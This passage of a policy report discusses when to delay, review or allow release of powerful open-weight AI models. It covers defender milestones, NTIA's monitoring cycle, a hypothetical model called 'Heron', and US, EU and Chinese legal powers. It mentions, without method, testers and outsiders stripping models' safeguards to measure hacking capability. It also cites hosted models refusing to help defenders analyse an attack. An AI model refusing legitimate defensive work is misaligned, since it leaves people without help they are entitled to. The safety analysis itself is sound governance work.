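### Release when defences are ready

A release can also depend entirely on what defenders have achieved. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source software that others rely on, and help for organisations that could not install patches alone. The weights would stay private until the developer or the defenders showed that this work was complete.

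Tying release to a repair milestone puts the delay to its intended use, but nobody may be willing to pay for the repairs. A developer that profits from being the only seller could fund them slowly, and one that wants to publish could set easy targets. And if a rival publishes an equally capable open model when maintainers have repaired 60% of the flaws, keeping the first model private until they reach 90% protects almost nobody. A milestone rule therefore needs a date or an event that forces a review even if defenders are not ready.

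Choosing which defenders get the model early is also hard. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected organisations other than the vendor, because it has seen such sharing lead to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who is included. Those problems would be worse with copies of the weights than with a report, which is another reason to give defenders hosted access instead.

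### The cycle NTIA proposed

All four designs need someone to keep gathering evidence between decisions. In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended a cycle in which the US government would collect evidence about open and closed models, evaluate it against thresholds chosen in advance, and act if the risk clearly outweighed the benefit.

NTIA's *Recommendations*, the chapter that describes the cycle, asks the government to keep a list of specific risks, with early-warning indicators for each risk, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. It also asks the government to track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the open-closed lag, because a restriction works best before an open model has the capability. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks.

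An appendix to the report shows how the cycle might work for weapons. One indicator is how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from those sold only by heavily regulated suppliers to those sold in a local shop. The appendix lists possible responses for each combination, such as restricting the model, restricting the materials or doing nothing. NTIA presented these as examples, not as recommended thresholds.

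The appendix also shows how a restriction could become unnecessary without any change to the model. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a lightly regulated supplier, the government would consider restricting either the model or the materials. If those suppliers were heavily regulated, the suggested response would be to do nothing. But if an average person could make the weapon, the model would still need restricting even with heavily regulated suppliers. A reviewer could fill in the same grid at each review to see whether the suggested response had changed.

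NTIA did not say how often to repeat the cycle or how a restriction should end. It assumed that weights would remain open while the government looked for a reason to intervene. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists mandatory staged release as an option but gives no timetable. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) urged "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests scaled to the risk, and a strong bias towards access. It also set no time periods.

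The cycle lost its political support within six months. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under which NTIA had written the report. Commey describes the later policy as promoting open models at home and among allies while restricting the supply of chips to competitors. The government does not appear to have published the list of risks, indicators and thresholds that NTIA proposed.

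CAISI still does part of the first step by measuring how far leading open models trail the American frontier. But it published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.AI released the weights. By NTIA's reasoning, a restriction would have done little good by then, whatever legal powers the government used.

### What should reopen a decision

The release memorandum that Commey recommends would record who could already get a similar capability, which protections defenders expected to have, and when they expected to have them. Each later reviewer could start by checking whether those predictions came true. If the first reviewer expected an open substitute within four months and none had appeared after eight, the estimates behind the refusal would need correcting.

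Commey lists four events that should each start a review before the next generation of models arrives. These reopening triggers don't all favour release.

New open weights from a foreign developer can reduce the marginal risk of releasing the restricted model if they match its dangerous capabilities. A large fall in running costs is harder to interpret, because it would make the restricted model more useful to attackers with little money after release, but would do the same for open models they can already download. If people remove the safeguards from a similar published model, the reviewer should expect them to remove this model's safeguards too, which weakens the case for releasing it with default safeguards.

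The last trigger is a failure to deliver promised protections. Under Project Zero's earlier rules, if a vendor said it would not repair a flaw, Project Zero stopped treating the flaw as a security matter and published the details. That would be a bad rule for releasing weights. If the owners of old hospital equipment said they couldn't repair it, the reviewer should first ask whether they could disconnect or replace it.

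Triggers need precise wording, or the parties will argue about whether one has occurred. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group separates a threshold into the concern, the way to measure it, the value that counts and the action that follows. For a restricted hacking model, the concern might be that a public substitute exists, measured by how many complete exploits a modified open model can build on similar hardware. If that number reached 80% of the restricted model's total, it could start a 30-day review. The reviewer would still have to weigh the other evidence before deciding.

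The developer should not make that decision alone, because its interests differ from the public's. Commey points out that a restriction protects a laboratory's subscription revenue and control over customers even if it gives defenders no useful time. A laboratory may also release the weights too soon, to undercut a competitor or establish its model as a standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

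### Outcomes between release and refusal

A review can end with the developer releasing a substitute for the full model, such as a smaller model that lacks the dangerous skill or a version trained on filtered data. Testers would have to modify and test the substitute separately, since a small model can learn a good deal from a larger one's answers. A filtered version usually requires new training, so the reviewer should ask for it at the first refusal rather than at the final review.

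Other partial outcomes widen access without publishing anything. For emergencies, Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model on their own systems, or that a provider offer identified responders a special mode for one incident at a time. The provider would isolate their work, keep logs that nobody could secretly alter, and review them afterwards. This could meet the need Hugging Face had in July 2026, when hosted models refused to analyse an attack.

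Partial outcomes reduce the losses from a refusal, so they can make it easier for a reviewer to put off the main decision. Each one should include a date for reconsidering whether to release the full weights.

### A hypothetical model from refusal to release

Here is an invented example of how these rules could fit together. Heron is a closed model that is very good at hacking but no better at biology than existing open models. Its restriction ends unless the reviewer renews it, but if the reviewer misses the deadline, the case goes to a second body.

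In March, the developer asks to publish Heron's weights. Testers remove its safeguards, train it further and find that it builds complete exploits in 30 of 100 tasks. The best open model does so in six after the same treatment. The reviewer refuses, and selected defenders get hosted access the same day, which starts a six-month countdown.

The memorandum estimates that if Heron stayed closed, the chance of having a substitute by September would be 63% for state agencies, 22% for volunteer maintainers and 5% for amateur attackers. These figures come from Commey's formula, with assumed yearly rates of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. Release would therefore give most volunteers a capability they would otherwise lack, but it would also do so for nearly every amateur attacker. The reviewer decides that too many systems are still vulnerable to accept that, and sets two milestones. Maintainers should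 repair 90% of the serious flaws Heron finds in an agreed set of programs, and 80% of exposed systems should run the repaired versions.

| Review | Heron's exploits per 100 tasks | Best open model's exploits | Flaws repaired | Systems updated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30 | 6 | None yet | None yet | Refuse, give defenders access |
| June, early trigger | 30 | 14 | 45% | 25% | Keep restriction, allow a smaller version |
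| September, six months | 38 | 22 | 80% | 55% | Renew for three months |
| December, final | 39 | 36 | 92% | 81% | Allow publication |

In June, a foreign developer releases a model that matches Heron on general benchmarks. The memorandum lists new foreign weights as a trigger, so the reviewer has 30 days to respond. The new model builds only 14 exploits and needs eight times as much hardware, so it is not yet an adequate substitute. The reviewer keeps the restriction but lets Heron's developer publish a small version of the model, which builds only five exploits even after modification.

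By September, better tools have raised Heron's score to 38, although its weights haven't changed. The best open model has reached 22. Defenders have missed both milestones but are still making progress, and the testers find far fewer new flaws when they rerun Heron on the updated programs. The reviewer renews the restriction for three months and asks the developer to help pay to install repairs at hospitals and utilities.

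In December, another open model builds 36 exploits on hardware similar to Heron's. Heron builds 39, a difference that could be due to chance, and defenders have met both milestones. The reviewer allows the developer to publish the full weights with default safeguards. If Heron had still been far ahead, the milestones alone might not have justified release, because how quickly testers were finding new flaws would also have mattered.

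In the same case, automatic expiry after six months would have allowed publication in September, when Heron was well ahead of every open model and 45% of exposed systems still lacked the repairs. Under a standing restriction, the developer could have reapplied in December, but Heron would have stayed closed if the company had lost interest. A rule based only on milestones would also have allowed release in December. But if repairs had stalled at 70%, that rule would have kept Heron closed even though anyone with similar hardware could download a model about as good at hacking.

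## What governments can require now, and where their reach ends

In the Heron example, a reviewer could forbid a developer to publish a model's weights, but few real officials clearly had that power at the start of December 2026. The European Commission can restrict general-purpose models on the EU market, and the Chinese government can stop its own companies from publishing weights. The United States has a voluntary testing programme, an export control power that it has not used on a public release, and a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release for 90 days at a time.

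| Regime | Can it delay or forbid a weight release? | Who decides | Must anyone revisit the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | No, it is voluntary | The developer | No |
| US export letters | Perhaps, before publication | Commerce Department | No fixed date |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, every 90 days |
| California and New York laws | No, they require safety plans and reports | The developer | Large developers review their plans yearly |
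| EU AI Act | Yes | European Commission | No fixed date |
| Chinese law | Yes, in practice | Central government | Within two years, for temporary export controls |

### A voluntary American test that leaves out open weights

The American programme comes from the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which also created Gold Eagle. The order required agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber skills. Developers who take part give the government access for up to 30 days.

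In the order, these 30 days come before the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", although news reports usually say they come before its release. The public may wait much longer, and the order sets no period for that wait. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Thirty days may be just enough, since CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. But the order would not let testers stop a release if they found something alarming. It states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance for publishing a model.

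The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The reported exemption for open weights is in the framework. Officials finished the framework by August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not published it in September. The known details come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing. The headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describes a broader exemption. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, says the exemption also covers American open-weight models, although they might face review later if their capabilities jump.

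The government loses little by leaving Chinese open-weight models out of pre-release testing, because their developers were unlikely to volunteer them and anyone can test them after publication. It loses more by leaving out American ones, because testers lose their only chance to examine those models while the developer can still decide against release. Testers keep that chance for closed models, even though a developer can withdraw those at any time.

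CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. A later reviewer therefore could not count on finding any record of the first test.

### Export controls before and after publication

Tech Policy Press calls the programme voluntary in name only, because the government could use export controls against a company that refused to cooperate. The government had already used such controls on Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched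 both models off for everyone.

The letter relied on two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The government had not previously treated access to a hosted model as an export. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) considers the government's authority unsettled.

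A letter of this kind may not be enough to forbid a weight release. Posting weights online gives them to foreigners, but American export rules generally do not cover technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restriction. Commerce could control unpublished weights, but the control would lapse once they were public. No one has tested whether the department could punish a developer for the upload itself. It wrote a special rule that treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export, but it has no such rule for weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the January 2025 export rule on closed models excluded publicly released weights.

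An export control could also fail to stop the people it targets. Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access, while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Even if only Americans could download a model, a single copy sent abroad would defeat the control.

The letters are a poor way to review decisions. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and court review. The government changed its decision within three weeks,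 faster than any schedule in this field would have required, but nobody could have forced it to.

### Free speech

A US law against publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless.

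The closest cases concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Weights look more like the DVD program, since nobody writes them by hand and hardly anyone can read them. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can check an experiment would have a stronger First Amendment claim than a company releasing a product.

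Even if a court took the *Corley* approach, the government would have to show that the restriction served an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. That would be hard to show if anyone could already download an equally dangerous model. A reviewer's comparison with open models could therefore become part of the government's legal defence.

If a court treated a release licence as censorship in advance, the government would face stricter rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A standing restriction that a developer can lift only by proving its model safe would fit badly with that ruling, and a short restriction that the government has to justify again at each renewal would fit better.

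### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, comes closest to the design in which a restriction expires unless renewed. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm must occur by certain means, such as a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.

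Unusually, the bill covers developers who first host a model and later decide to publish its weights. Publishing the weights would count as a "substantial modification" if it called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report with the results of its assessments, even if it had already published one for the hosted version. But the developer could publish the report on the same day as the weights, so this requirement would not give anyone time to object.

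Stopping a release would take four steps and require the Secretary of Commerce to find that the release presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
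3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written reasons and the conditions for lifting it. It lapses after 90 days.
4. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding, based on the facts at that time.

The developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. After a refusal, the Secretary could dismiss another application if it presented no new facts. This process resembles the reopening triggers that Commey recommends, but only the developer could apply, not a hospital or scientist who wanted the weights.

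Officials renewing an order every 90 days would face about 12 deadlines in three years, and the bill would make a missed one hard to fix. A final order requires a provisional order to be in force, and the Secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. If the provisional order lapsed, a developer could therefore publish the weights the next morning, and officials might have no lawful way to stop it even if they noticed in time. Congress could fix this by allowing late renewal while the weights remained private.

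The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which may also exclude the cases that matter most for open weights. A model that could become dangerous in two years, when attackers have better tools, might not qualify on the day its developer wants to publish it, and an order issued two years later could not retrieve the copies.

The bill is ambiguous about whether marginal risk should be measured against what other AI models already provide. For weapons, it counts only help that is "not publicly available", which suggests that a release could be acceptable if a rival's open model already gives the same help. But a separate exclusion covers information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that other AI models do not count as public sources.

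Officials would review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. If more efficient training made a lower threshold necessary, Congress would have to change the law.

Despite its short deadlines, the bill also has weaknesses under the *Freedman* test. With one exception, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a developer might wait 45 days for judicial review. The developer would also have to bring the case itself.

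### Where Congress and the states stand

The FRONTIER Act is not law. It has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) finds support for frontier safety rules in both parties but expects divided government to make their timing uncertain.

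Under an earlier draft from the same sponsors, auditing and transparency duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The deadline would have prompted Congress to reconsider the law as technology changed, but a busy Congress could also have let the duties lapse without deciding to.

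Another bill shows how easily lawmakers can write rules that only a closed model can meet. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company can shut down a model it hosts, but nobody can shut down copies that strangers have downloaded, so the requirement could amount to a ban on open weights at the frontier unless the final text made an exception.

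The states rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan. All frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law doesn't let officials block a release. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments made it similar to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes Illinois' SB 315 as closely related, and says the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

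### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of most open models from preparing the technical documentation it otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the model's weights and design. Developers must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the model's training data.

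This exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model above its compute threshold. According to the Act's preamble, an open licence is not enough reason to excuse such a model. The exemption is based on the idea that an open release already discloses much of what the paperwork would, but disclosure doesn't prevent misuse. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the weights will be open, the developer has to do nearly all of this before publishing them.

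A developer doesn't need approval from European officials before releasing a model, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. This can happen while the model is still in training. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it, and then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

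These powers work best when Europeans already use a model through a website and its developer now wants to publish the weights, because the Commission would know about the model and could act before the release. They are much less useful when a model first appears as a download, since recalling it would achieve little. Özcan and colleagues judged in July 2025 that existing rules were not equipped for releases that nobody can recall. The Commission can now use enforcement to prevent such a release, but only if it notices the danger in time.

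Under the Act, the Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer can ask it to reconsider after six months if it offers detailed new reasons, and if the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again after another six months. This rule applies only to the classification. The Act sets no date for reviewing a restriction on release, but a legislature that wanted one could copy the rule's wording.

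The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the law, goes a little further in taking account of rivals' models. Signatories promise to protect their weights strongly against theft, except when a model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, so it could relax security too early for a model that is average overall but unusually good at hacking.

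### China

In July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as unconditional support, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. China's main regulation on generative AI also gives equal weight to development and security. In Webster's view, the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

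Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". Officials therefore did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would change their minds, since the government already closely watches what people do online and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might change their minds, but notes that American and British testers found recent Chinese models well behind the frontier at hacking.

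Webster published this on 17 August, before Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights and foreign testers found that the model could build complete browser exploits. The government allowed that release too. Outsiders can't tell whether it doubted the danger or accepted the risk, because China has published no rule specifying what a model would have to do for officials to intervene.

China's national AI Safety Governance Framework may eventually restrict when developers can release model weights. Its second version, from September 2025, warned that flaws in open models spread to the products built on them and that criminals can use such models to train malicious ones. A third version followed in September 2026. The first two versions gave developers guidance but did not require a licence to release weights, so a company could have followed them and still chosen its own release date.

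The export-control proposal of October 2026 could have more force. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. A rule could cover open weights without mentioning them. If it controlled the export of an AI technology and treated a public upload as an export, a developer would need permission to publish. If it exempted public information, as American rules do, open releases could continue while private transfers needed a licence. Companies that depend on Chinese models should look for that exemption in the final text.

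China's Export Control Law of 2020 allows temporary controls on items that are not on the permanent list. These controls last no more than two years, and officials must assess before they expire whether to drop them, extend them or make them permanent. Two years is long compared with the recent lag between closed and open models, but the law requires a second decision, which American export letters do not.

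Chinese controls on releasing weights would affect users everywhere. Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text that OpenRouter handled in mid-2026, according to The National Law Review. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, treats the prospect as a problem for national independence (its subtitle refers to "AI sovereignty"). A country that had built its services on Chinese weights could keep running them but would not get the next version, and its services would fall behind over a few years.

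### Enforcing a ban once the weights are out

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers and colleagues (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could carry it out. A ban is fairly simple to carry out before a model is published, when the government can order one known company not to upload the weights, but after publication the government has to find everyone who holds a copy.

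Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, so even a government order issued the day after a release would leave many copies in private hands.

A government can still make those copies harder to find and run. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Tech Policy Press names two that American law can reach, hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies that rent out computing power. It expects a ban to push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies and users would not look for them.

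That would probably deter amateurs, the group that restrictions affect most in Commey's model. It would do much less to stop anyone willing to spend an afternoon searching. An American order would not bind ModelScope, a large Chinese hosting site run by Alibaba. In 2023 the French company Mistral released a model by posting a link for a file-sharing network, in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no single site holds it. A ban would also prevent law-abiding defenders from having their cloud provider run the model during an attack.

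Cloud companies would have trouble recognising a banned model. They could compare customers' files with a digital fingerprint of the original, but changing one number in the weights changes the fingerprint. They could also question customers who rent 64 accelerators at once, the number Kimi K3 needs. But a customer could lie, and a compressed copy might need far fewer accelerators.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would automatically cover versions of a model that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, as well as later models trained largely on the original's answers. This would stop a developer from evading an order by renaming its model. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not apply to an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights and then removed the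 model's refusals.

European rules have a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes far less. Ordinary criminal law still applies to a person who uses the altered copy in an attack, and Executive Order 14409 makes such cases a priority for prosecutors, but prosecution comes after the harm.

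Foreign developers are even harder to reach. The United States could fine a Chinese company's American business, bar its models from government work or forbid American clouds to host them. These measures might matter to a company that earns money abroad. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's strategy as giving the weights away to sell the services around them, and compares it to Huawei's in telecoms. The measures would matter less to a company that mainly wants influence or investment at home. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would leave the rest of the world to build on Chinese models.

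### What a country can do alone

A single country could run most of the review process. It could test its own developers' models, keep a register of restrictions, give defenders early access and set expiry dates. It could also test foreign open models as soon as they appeared, which would supply the comparison each review needs. None of this requires another government's consent, and much of it would be useful even if the country never refused a release.

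A government cannot control how long refusing a release remains useful, because that depends on when someone abroad publishes an equivalent model. Suppose foreign open releases give adversaries a substitute at a rate of 3 a year, in line with a four-month lag, and theft and other routes add 0.5 a year. Adversaries would then wait 3.4 months on average, by Commey's formula. They would wait eight months if an international agreement cut the rate from foreign releases to 1 a year, and two years if it stopped those releases altogether. The reduced rates of 1 and 0 are invented, but they show why an agreement could achieve more than a stricter rule at home.

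| Part of a review regime | Can one country do it alone? | What agreement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models and keeping records | Yes | Comparable results, fewer repeated tests |
| Early access for defenders | Yes | Repairs to software maintained abroad |
| Delaying its own developers' releases | Yes | A delay that lasts longer than the open-closed lag |
| Removing models from hosting sites and clouds | Partly | Fewer foreign copies to download |
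| A limit on total risk | No | A common baseline and a share for each country |

Tech Policy Press argues that the United States and China could cooperate on narrow, technical issues, as they already do against online scams and child abuse networks. It suggests requiring safety tests for any model sold in the American market, which would give China a reason to negotiate. Exempting open models from the tests would remove that reason. In September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to continue talks on AI. These talks would be a natural place to start cooperating, but they do not bind either country's developers.

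A promise not to publish certain weights would be easier to verify than a promise not to train a model, because anyone can see a publication. The other government would notice a breach within hours, but it could not recall the copies, and the government accused of the breach might claim that somebody had leaked the weights. As an easier first step, each government could agree to warn the other 30 days before one of its developers publishes a model that passes a shared test of its ability to build exploits. Each would keep the right to decide for itself whether to allow publication, and defenders in both countries would have a month to prepare.
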